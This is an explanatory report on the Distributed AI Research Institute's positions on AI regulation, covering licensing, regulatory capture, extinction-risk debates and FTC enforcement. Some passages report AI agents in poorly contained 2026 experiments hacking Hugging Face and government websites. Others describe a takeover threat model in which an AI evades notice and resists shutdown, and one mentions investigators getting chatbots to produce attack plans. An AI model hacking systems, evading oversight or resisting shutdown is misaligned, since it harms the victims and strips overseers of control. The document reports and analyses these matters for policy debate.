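# The Distributed AI Research Institute's positions on AI regulation and policy

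## What DAIR is and who speaks for it on policy

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a nonprofit that studies how artificial intelligence affects the people with the least say over it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded it in December 2021, a year after Google forced her out in a dispute over a research paper. Its researchers, organisers and activists live in North America, Europe and Africa. DAIR's leaders want regulators to apply existing laws to AI companies, and they want developers to answer for the data and labour behind their products. They distrust rules justified mainly by the idea that AI might one day destroy humanity.

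### The paper and the break with Google

In 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. She had written a paper on large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. These models, which underlie today's chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. The paper became known as "Stochastic Parrots", after its image of a machine that strings likely words together without understanding them. The broadcaster Democracy Now!, in *Deep Unlearning* (2026), listed the paper's warnings as the models' financial cost, their environmental impact and their propensity to promote racism. Gebru told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune ran as *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), that she and her co-authors saw a rush towards ever larger models and wanted people to think about the consequences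 first.

Gebru gave her account of the dispute to MIT Technology Review in December 2020, and Google declined to comment on it. She said a Google vice president told her in November to retract the paper. She wrote a six-page reply to the objections she could gather and asked for a conversation. Google responded by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, criticized the paper in an email for missing some of the literature. Gebru countered that it had 128 citations, and that the authors had sent drafts to many of the researchers they cited and sought out people likely to disagree. Google ended her employment on December 2. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship".

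Some of DAIR's later policy views appear in outline in that interview. Gebru said that technology companies would never regulate themselves and needed outside oversight. She wanted labour and whistleblower protection for the companies' researchers. She also complained that New Orleans had used software from the data company Palantir for predictive policing without a vote, a bill or public discussion. When the interviewer asked what else an external oversight system might contain, she said she would have to think more about it.

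She also demanded research that depended on neither corporations nor DARPA, the US military's research agency, and DAIR is her attempt to supply it. The encyclopedia entry *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to December 2021. DAIR says in its statement of purpose that AI "is not inevitable", that its harms are preventable, and that it can do good when the people it affects help to shape it. In an early project that fits this description, Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, used satellite images to study how apartheid still marks the layout of the country's towns.

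The same statement also commits DAIR to blocking AI "when it creates more harm than good", which goes further than supporting lawsuits or asking companies to pay for damage. Gebru told the Associated Press that DAIR wanted to be free to conclude that a system should not exist at all.

DAIR's funding has come from foundations. Code for Science & Society, the nonprofit that housed DAIR at its launch, named the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as its backers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DAIR Institute* entry, which quotes the Washington Post, adds the Rockefeller Foundation and puts the total at $3.7 million. Later grants are smaller. Ford Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* record shows $1.1 million in core support from October 2023 to September 2025, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*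 page lists $800,000 in 2025 for general operating costs over 22 months. No AI company appears among these donors, so DAIR's leaders can criticise the industry without risking their funding, although foundations have priorities too. In June 2026 Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that the first thing American science needs is funding that comes from neither corporations nor the military.

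### The people

Gebru, DAIR's founder, is still its executive director; Scientific American and Democracy Now! both described her as founder and executive director in summer 2026. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who also came from Google's Ethical AI team, is director of research, according to DAIR's *Alex Hanna* page. Hanna studies the data used to build AI and how that data deepens inequalities of race, gender and class. Most of the policy views in the following sections come from these two.

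Several others study labour, and some of them have done the work they study. Krystal Kauffman began taking small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work, in 2015. DAIR's *Krystal Kauffman* page now lists her as a research fellow and the former lead organiser of Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers. Adrienne Williams, another research fellow, started organising in 2018 while teaching at a charter school owned by a technology company, and organised more from 2020, after working as an Amazon delivery driver. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist, is a research lead at DAIR and heads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany. Adio Dinika, a political scientist, has done fieldwork on platform labour in several African countries. All four are concerned with data workers, the people paid to label, filter or moderate the material that AI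 systems learn from or produce.

The team list on DAIR's website still shows Kauffman as leading Turkopticon, which is out of date, so the undated entries for Williams and Dinika may be outdated too. The list also includes Bender, but it gives her university posts and no job at the institute.

### Whose position is it?

Bender's collaborations show why views should be attributed to DAIR with caution. She does not work there, but she wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Gebru and the 2025 book *The AI Con* with Hanna, with whom she also hosts a podcast. The views in the book are Bender and Hanna's, and their co-authorship does not commit DAIR to them.

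The strongest evidence of an institutional position is a text that DAIR issues in its own name, such as the statement of purpose. DAIR has issued few such texts on regulation, and a page on its site can have other authors. For example, the site carries a March 2023 response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, titled *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. As the title shows, it comes from the paper's listed authors, who include Bender.

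Joint documents come next. When DAIR signs a letter as an organisation, it accepts the letter's demands, though it may have had little influence on the wording and might have ranked the demands differently. When individual researchers sign, as with a 2023 brief on the European Union's AI Act, they commit themselves rather than DAIR. Books are more considered than interviews and usually more detailed, but they too express only the writer's views.

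Much of the policy talk happens in interviews and podcasts, but these are the weakest evidence of what DAIR as a body thinks. Speakers respond to particular questions, editors cut their answers, and their views change. In a 2017 talk, Gebru used the seat belt as a model for responsible AI, describing a safety feature that car makers resisted for years before it became normal. She told Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that she would no longer give that example and would instead ask how cars came to dominate transport and whose idea that was. Quoting the 2017 talk as DAIR's view of product safety would be wrong, both because Gebru has since dropped the example and because the institute did not exist when she gave it.

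A view that the founder and head of a small institute has repeated for years is good evidence of where the institute leans, and counting only official statements would leave DAIR with hardly any policy positions. It makes sense to name the speaker, and to credit DAIR itself when it has published or signed something.

The public mostly hears from Gebru. In August 2026, Democracy Now! broadcast an interview with her titled after her book *Deep Unlearning*, published that year. In September she won a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize founded in 1980, "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The book and the prize are her own, and they bring her arguments to people who don't read policy briefs.

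### Comments and testimony

One would expect an institute to state its official positions in government consultations. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold AI systems to account, through regulation or otherwise, in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). It received roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

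Web searches for DAIR's part in this and other proceedings turn up very little:

- **NTIA, 2023 docket on AI accountability:** no comment from DAIR.
- **Federal Trade Commission, White House science office and US Copyright Office:** no comment from DAIR.
- **US Senate, October 2023:** DAIR signed a joint letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.
- **Testimony by Williams:** a biography mentions it, with no date or venue.
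- **Testimony by Hanna or Kauffman at a legislative hearing:** none.
- **European Parliament, November 2024:** Miceli was among the hosts of a public event with data workers.

Search engines do not index every filing, so a search could miss a DAIR comment among the 1,447. Whether Gebru herself testified remains an open question. DAIR's apparent absence is still notable because Data & Society, a comparable research group, did take part. In its filing, *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) asked for mandatory public documentation, impact assessments and means of redress. DAIR's small budget may partly explain its absence, but that is a guess.

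The Senate letter is the firmest item on the list. TechEquity Collaborative's *To Sen. Schumer* names DAIR among the signatories, alongside Data & Society and a union of Google workers. The groups sent it on the morning of a closed-door Senate forum on AI, whose guest list included 12 industry executives and one labour leader, according to Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress*. They asked Congress to put the health, safety and wages of data workers first, to strengthen the right to organise, and to deal with opaque software that decides whom to hire, whom to fire and what to pay. Kauffman spoke for the campaign in the press release under two titles, lead organiser of Turkopticon and research fellow at DAIR. It is unclear in which role Kauffman was speaking, but this hardly matters here because DAIR had signed the letter.

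The evidence for Williams's testimony is one line in the Social Science Research Council's profile *Adrienne Williams*, which places it within her work as a labour organiser, so the testimony is hers rather than DAIR's. Casilli (2024), in *AI Workers Go To Brussels*, announced the Brussels event as a dialogue that he, Miceli and Leïla Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament, would hold with workers from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States. The event, which was also not a formal hearing, grew out of a project to map data work in nine European countries. The resulting report carries DAIR's name along with those of other research groups and The Left, Chaibi's group in the parliament.

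### Before release and after harm

Much of the argument over DAIR's views is about when the law should step in. It can act before a product is released, as when a drug company must show a regulator evidence that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it. For AI, the strictest version is licensing, under which a company needs a government permit to build or release certain models. A milder version is pre-release scrutiny, which requires a model to undergo checks before release, with or without a permit. The alternative is to allow the release and hold the company liable if the product does damage. A job applicant might sue over a hiring program that discriminates, or a consumer agency might take a company to court for lying about what its chatbot can do.

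The choice also determines who has the burden of proof. Before release, the company usually has to show that its product is acceptable, whereas after harm, the injured person or the agency usually has to show that the product caused the damage and that the company broke the law, often while the company holds the best evidence.

Liability can still prevent harm, because companies look ahead. Suppose a faulty hiring program will do $10 million of damage, and there is a one in ten chance that someone discovers this and wins in court. The company can expect to pay $1 million on average, and if it cares only about money, it will spend no more than that on fixing the program. Better-funded enforcers or more open records would raise the odds, and with them the company's incentive to fix it. But the threat of a lawsuit doesn't work well when the damage is more than a company could ever pay for, which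 is the standard argument for regulating before harm occurs. Early rules, though, require officials to know in advance what to test for, which is hard when the same model can write poems, screen tenants and answer medical questions.

Some measures do both jobs. A duty to document training data applies before release, and the documents can later help someone prove a case.

Gebru's best-known remark on AI regulation leans towards acting before harm occurs. Asked in 2022 what she wanted from the White House and Congress, she told the Associated Press that companies should "have to prove to us that they're not causing harms". She said citizens had to prove the harm each time, and by the time anyone talked about regulation, the companies had moved on. She compared them to drug makers, who face punishment if they fail to look for dangers. Taken literally, her proposal is close to requiring approval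 before sale, but she did not mention permits, and a court could also shift the burden of proof onto companies after the harm. The remark came in an interview, and DAIR's statement of purpose contains no such rule. Still, it suggests that she wants more than for companies to be held liable afterwards.

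## Why DAIR distrusts licensing and rules based on extinction risk

### The pause letter and the reply

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it (Goudarzi, 2023). They warned that machine minds might one day outnumber and replace humans, and wanted developers to build powerful systems only with good reason to think the effects would be positive and the risks manageable (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

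The signatories cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, and its listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement on 31 March, which DAIR carries on its website. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They also traced the letter to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today (passage reproduced in Axbom, 2023). Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

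In its summary of the reply, DAIR said that the harms of "so-called AI" are happening now and result from the actions of the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It said regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Despite their quarrel, Gebru and the pause letter's signatories both wanted to shift the burden of proof onto developers, though they disagreed about which harms developers should have to rule out. The signatories wanted confidence in a system's safety before anyone built it, and they said unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions alone. Gebru had told the Associated Press a few months before the letter that companies should have to prove they were not causing harm.

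### Altman's licensing plan

Six weeks later, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of AI models "above a threshold of capabilities".

Senators' questions brought out more details of the plan, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence from a specialised commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need licences, said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about a new agency, and accepted that the agency should be able to revoke licences. He also wanted companies to publish test results for their models and called independent audits "very important". Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about the agency. She wanted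 rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and thought existing regulators could handle many of the issues.

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and more than 350 others also signed it. By the end of May, Altman had both asked for licences and warned of extinction, and critics of regulatory capture have this combination in mind.

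It is unclear whether Gebru, Hanna or DAIR ever explicitly rejected licensing. The March reply can't have been a response to Altman's testimony, which came later. Gebru and Hanna have since warned about who writes the rules and on what grounds, and their opposition to licensing is inferred from those warnings. That opposition is also easy to overstate, since Gebru's 2022 remark about proving the absence of harm would fit a licensing law quite well, and the 2023 brief on the EU's AI Act, which some DAIR researchers signed, called for scrutiny before release. The evidence supports the narrower reading that they distrust licensing that AI companies help to design and that lawmakers justify by the fear of extinction.

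### The argument about capture

DAIR argues that companies, and the people who run them, cause the harm AI does today. In its view, talk of extinction draws attention away from those companies and towards imagined machines. The companies then present themselves as the only ones who can control the machines, and so get to help write the rules.

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that the coded message of this rhetoric is that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control AI, and that anyone else will bring an apocalypse. She connected the rhetoric to the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic want and to their plans to go public.

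*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, the best-known proponent of a long-standing economic theory of how industries come to control their regulators. Stigler held that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. AI is a likely candidate for this kind of control because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and they know far more about their products than officials do. The paper cautions that this doesn't make all regulation futile or harmful.

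Licensing could help large companies. Suppose the tests for a licence cost $20 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of that on them, while a newcomer with $10 million could not afford to apply. The licensing agency would also need people who understand the most advanced models, and most of them work for the companies it would license. A capability threshold would exempt small developers only until their models were good enough to compete.

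An executive who sincerely fears extinction can still propose rules that happen to protect their own company. Gebru seems to allow for this, since she told Duran that the billionaires behind AI "want to save the world" and have talked about existential risk for as long as they have been in the field.

### Who causes the harm

Hanna applied the argument to a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in spring 2026. One speaker, the AI researcher David Krueger, said companies were trying to build systems that could act for long periods without human oversight. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of her podcast with Bender, Hanna objected that Krueger was "displacing accountability" (Bender and Hanna, 2026). She wanted attention on the decisions that people in companies and governments make about which critical systems an AI tool may control.

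Events a few months later supported Hanna on this point. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) report in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that AI companies ran badly designed experiments that summer, leading to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were not yet on sale. MacCarthy and Beier blame the companies' testing procedures, which were too weak to prevent foreseeable damage, so responsibility lies with people and corporations, as DAIR argues in its summary.

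But the incidents also resemble what Krueger feared. MacCarthy and Beier trace the danger to the alignment problem, the unsolved technical difficulty of getting AI models to do only what their developers intend. A company can be fully to blame for an experiment and still have lost control of the model in it. If an AI system killed a great many people, that too would follow from a company's decision to build and run it. Knowing that companies cause the harm helps a court decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't establish how large the harm could become.

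### Where the attention goes

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is harder to establish. Hanna's example is Sanders, who has a long record on labour rights. Hanna complained that on the panel he mentioned data centres and workers only as asides before returning to the end of humanity. Mitchell had made a similar point about the pause letter, telling Reuters that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people don't have.

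The same podcast contains evidence on the other side. Bender recalled that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had held nine forums on AI, one of them entirely on existential risk. She meant this as proof that the subject gets too much attention, but the other eight forums were on other subjects. Sanders, at least, had not abandoned labour issues to focus on extinction. A few weeks before the panel, he gave a press conference with union leaders. The episode's guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, attended and found it "really on point" about the threat to workers, apart from a few lines about doom.

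Attention to one risk may not reduce attention to others. A politician who comes to fear AI companies for one reason may become more willing to regulate them for other reasons. Bender partly conceded this when she said that Krueger sounded as if he was holding the companies to account, and guessed that this was how his side had won Sanders over. A handful of hearings is not enough to show that extinction talk crowds out other concerns. That would require comparing legislatures or periods with more and less of it.

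The more modest worry that industry influence leads to lopsided rules has better support. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence.

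### What companies say when they lobby

If AI companies gain influence over regulation by talking about extinction, such talk should be common in their lobbying. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to research sponsorship, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two people read each article separately and then resolved their disagreements. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

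The researchers also recorded how companies and governments justified their actions. They found such justifications in 49 of the articles and sorted them into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Extinction risk is not among the 11. In this sample, companies that wanted to influence the rules mostly argued for fewer of them.

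The sample has limits, though. Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers had shared news about capture, so predictably they all contained some. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of three international AI summits, and the team had filtered the headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" and "regulat-". The choice of articles made a big difference, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the forum's articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. In their first judgements, the readers agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no label in common on 35.

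Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or its effect on the rules. A count of 249 instances in selected articles can't show how often companies succeed, or whether regulation would have been different without them. Some of the most common mechanisms, such as disregarding copyright or privacy law, are closer to ordinary lawbreaking than to shaping regulation. The Reuters articles stop in March 2025, so they don't cover what the companies have said since.

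Altman's record after 2023 fits poorly with the theory that he warned of extinction to get licensing. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, a senator asked him about a European-style system of "heavy-handed prior approval", and he said it would be "disastrous". He also said he didn't think the industry needed the government's standards institute to set AI standards, though it could be helpful, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, noticed that he barely mentioned safety in this testimony, after mentioning it dozens of times in 2023.

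Altman gave up on licensing when OpenAI was richer and had more to protect, which is odd if licensing was a way to keep out rivals. A simpler explanation is that he adapted to his audience. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had turned from reining AI in to building more of it. That is still self-interest, and it may still lead to regulatory capture, but it did not depend on talk of extinction. By September 2026 Altman's tone had changed again. He called the government's voluntary review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

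Gebru's account better fits the events of that autumn. On 29 September President Trump and a group of technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later she told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She accused the companies of marketing their products as all-powerful while lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. Her complaint here is that the rules are too weak, which would make little sense as an objection to an agency with the power to shut OpenAI down.

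The law professor Zephyr Teachout had made a more specific charge a few days earlier in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She wrote that companies were warning of catastrophe while asking for a regulator that deals only with AI, a federal override of state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. These requests are the best evidence for the capture argument, because each would free the companies from some law or official that can constrain them now. But the request for immunity could be innocent, since rivals who agree to slow down together might break competition law.

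### When staff raise the alarm

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field, because no company wants to slow down alone.

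The capture account explains part of this. A coordinated slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, and asking for tools does not commit anyone to using them. But the signatories did not ask for licences or exemptions, and a real slowdown would delay the products their pay and shares depend on.

The argument that such warnings are marketing is harder to apply to what employees reportedly say inside the companies. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both firms no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought training should stop. A company earns nothing from a model it keeps off the market, although calling a product too dangerous to sell can make it sound impressive. It is more likely that many of these people are afraid, though they could still be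 wrong about the danger.

A weakness of Gebru's theory is that it is hard to say what would count against it. She told Duran that the companies had stepped up the rhetoric because of their coming share sales, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to hold them, so either outcome could count as confirmation.

### Faulty or powerful

Much of the dispute depends on how capable the systems are. Gebru calls them "faulty, unreliable systems", and Bender said on the podcast that superintelligence was never going to happen. METR, which tests AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder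 set of tasks, and found that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Hanna objects that the tests behind such figures don't represent real work. In May 2026 Hanna gave the example of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems on which the best score had risen from 2% in late 2023 to about 94%. Hanna said companies often create the tests themselves and do well on them without showing that the skill carries over to other settings. Bender added that the answers may have been in the training data. These are fair criticisms of a single, much-used test. They apply less to METR, which doesn't sell models and whose newest tasks are harder, and still less to the summer's cyberattacks, which happened in the real world. Hanna also dismissed Krueger's claim that companies were using AI to write almost all their code and to automate research. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh,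 2026), METR has since reported that Anthropic's models are improving roughly twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup comes from AI doing a growing share of the work.

Gebru's word "unreliable" is more accurate than one might expect from these measurements. By definition, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half the tasks of that length, and a company that put it in charge of a hospital's records would soon run into such failures. Systems can be very capable and still be faulty. But the measurements do rule out the suggestion that their power is mainly marketing.

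High capability does not by itself establish a risk of extinction. To destroy humanity, an AI system would have to persistently pursue something its developers did not intend, escape notice or resist being switched off, and obtain the means to kill people everywhere faster than they could defend themselves. A time horizon on software tasks is relevant to some of these conditions, since a system that can work alone for days could do more damage before anyone stopped it. But it does not measure what the system would pursue, or whether anyone would give it access to laboratories or weapons.

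People close to the technology disagree about how likely an AI takeover is. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned of "a meaningful risk" of one within six to 12 months. His warning is a judgement rather than a measurement, but he is well placed to make it. It deserves more weight than Bender's "never", which offers no way to tell whether things are changing.

Hanna herself says the danger lies in what people connect these systems to. That applies even more to a system that often goes wrong, so unreliability is not reassuring either.

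### Regulating both

The usual reply to DAIR's leaders is that governments don't have to choose between addressing current harms and extinction risk. They regulate both kitchen hygiene and nuclear reactors, and few people think reactor rules are meant to distract from food safety. Some of the worst dangers of AI are more severe than today's discrimination cases but fall short of extinction. According to Kornbluh, US government investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. A rule against chatbots producing such plans would protect people now, whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

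The summer's failed experiments are a reason for a rule of the same kind. Because the damage came before any release, MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific standards for how companies develop and test their models. Such standards would have protected Hugging Face. They would also be an early defence if a future model started to escape its developers' control, and officials could enforce them without judging how likely that is. Lawsuits alone would work less well because they begin only after the damage.

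Legislators' time and regulators' budgets are limited, so the two goals can still compete, and DAIR's leaders have reason to ask which goal gets the staff. Their warning about capture matters most when lawmakers settle the terms of a new law. Licensing the most powerful models need not weaken a job applicant's discrimination claim, but it would if Congress overrode state law in exchange, which Teachout says is among the things the companies have been asking for.

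## Enforcing the laws that already exist

This approach applies existing laws, such as consumer protection, discrimination and labour law, to the companies that build or use AI. An American landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer program sorts the applications. A company can also already be held liable if it lies about a product or sells one that injures people. On this view, calling a product AI should not exempt anyone from these laws.

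In October 2026, Gebru complained to Goodman that AI companies were lobbying to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". That complaint makes sense only if those laws already apply to the companies to some extent.

She has not said that existing laws are enough. In May 2023 she told the Guardian "we need regulation", as Fortune (2023) reported. Her 2022 demand that companies prove they are not causing harm also goes beyond most current law.

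The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, is the US agency best placed to do what Gebru wants. Neither she nor Hanna appears to have commented on it directly. The closest comment is from Bender, Hanna's co-author, who does not work for DAIR. In a January 2025 post, Bender praised the FTC under Lina Khan, its chair at the time, as an example of "a functioning regulatory body".

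Khan had taken a similar position to Gebru's. On 25 April 2023 she appeared with the heads of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division. According to Fortune (2023), they said many of the most harmful AI products might already break civil rights and fraud laws. Khan said existing laws had no exemption for AI. The four agencies called their joint statement "Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination And Bias In Automated Systems", according to Hendrix (2024), in *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future*. The statement gave the agencies no new powers, but it served as a warning to companies.

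### How Section 5 works

The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Something is material if it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

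An FTC investigation usually starts after someone outside the agency notices a problem. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, lists bad press, independent audits, whistleblowers and consumer reports as common triggers. FTC staff can then ask a company for the evidence behind its advertising, which the company must have had when it made the claim. The law therefore already puts the burden of proof on the company, as Gebru wants, but only for claims the company chooses to make. Under this rule, a developer that says nothing about racial bias in its product doesn't need evidence about it.

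If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. The company can fight it before an administrative judge or settle by accepting a consent order, a list of things it must do or stop doing. The public then gets 30 days to comment on the settlement before the commissioners vote again. A final order has the force of law for the company's future conduct. In 2025, the FTC put the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

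The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for violating an order that resulted from that claim. A company that cares only about money might therefore reasonably risk making one.

### The Workado case

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool to detect whether a text was written by a person or an AI model, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC accused the company of deception. The tool's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy, according to the FTC's analysis of the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). In tests on non-academic text, the tool was about 53% accurate, and Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said it did "no better than a coin toss".

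The FTC's commissioners approved the final order that August by a vote of 3-0. Workado may no longer make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports for several years. The order lasts 20 years and covers detectors for images and video as well as text.

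None of its nine provisions requires Workado to pay anything. The company can keep selling the same detector if it describes the detector's accuracy honestly.

If a magazine editor had used Workado's detector and it had wrongly identified a freelancer's article as machine-written, the freelancer could have lost the commission. The FTC's case was about Workado's false promise to customers like the editor, but the freelancer would have bought nothing from Workado and been promised nothing. The official analysis gives the 53% figure for AI-generated text and does not report how often the tool misidentified human writing.

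The AI Now Institute points out that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it is used on. This is true in hiring, insurance and education, where the people being judged rarely have a say in whether a system is used. Honest advertising will help a school choose a better detector, but a student whom the detector wrongly accuses needs a right to challenge the result. DAIR's statement of purpose is mostly concerned with people in the student's position, whom consumer law protects only indirectly. Discrimination law can help them more directly if the errors fall on a group it covers.

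Workado was also an easy case because the company had published a number that someone could test. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to some patients than to others, there may be no advertised figure to check, and each patient sees only one set of answers.

### What enforcement misses

The AI Now Institute describes several weaknesses in applying the law only after harm occurs. The hardest work falls on people with few resources, such as journalists, researchers and victims. Victims who can attract publicity are more likely to get help. Cases often end too late to repair the damage, and it is difficult to find out where companies use AI.

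Proving what caused the harm is another obstacle. A rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used a model. To show discrimination, the applicant would need to learn which model was used and how it scored other people, but the employer and the developer hold those records. A duty to document AI systems would make such cases easier to bring.

In remarks posted on the AI Now Institute's site, Sarah Myers West, a leader of the institute and a former adviser to the FTC, recommends starting with "the existing laws on the books". She argues that an agency can create new guardrails by telling companies in particular cases what they may and may not do. But she has also warned that many agencies need more funding for the extra work and that court challenges are shrinking their reach.

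Existing statutes do not cover some harms. After OpenAI's poorly contained agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws were badly suited to AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If nobody at a company intended its agents to break in, a prosecutor may have no case, however careless the company was. Victims might still sue for negligence, but the hacking law, at least, does not work as Gebru assumed in her remark.

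Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that such gaps are the predictable result of relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare this to software programmers repeatedly patching old code, which makes each new feature harder to add. They want Congress to rebuild the regulatory system and create a new expert agency.

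DAIR does not seem to have answered these objections, though Gebru anticipated one of them when she complained about the burden of proof in the 2022 Fortune interview. The objections are strong reasons not to rely on enforcement alone, but nobody at DAIR appears to have proposed doing so.

The industry group NetChoice (2023) made a similar argument in a one-page table matching AI harms to laws and agencies that could already deal with them. It paired biased hiring with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and deepfakes with civil suits and state revenge-porn laws. NetChoice concluded that the country did not need "bigger government" to handle AI, which Gebru could reject while accepting most of the table.

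In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (September 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus supported making AI companies pay for the damage they cause, but objected to people on the libertarian right who used liability as an argument against regulation. A company that expects few successful lawsuits has good reason to say it welcomes liability. So it is hard to infer someone's politics from their call to enforce existing laws unless they also say how much funding enforcers should get and whether new rules should follow.

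### When the enforcers change their minds

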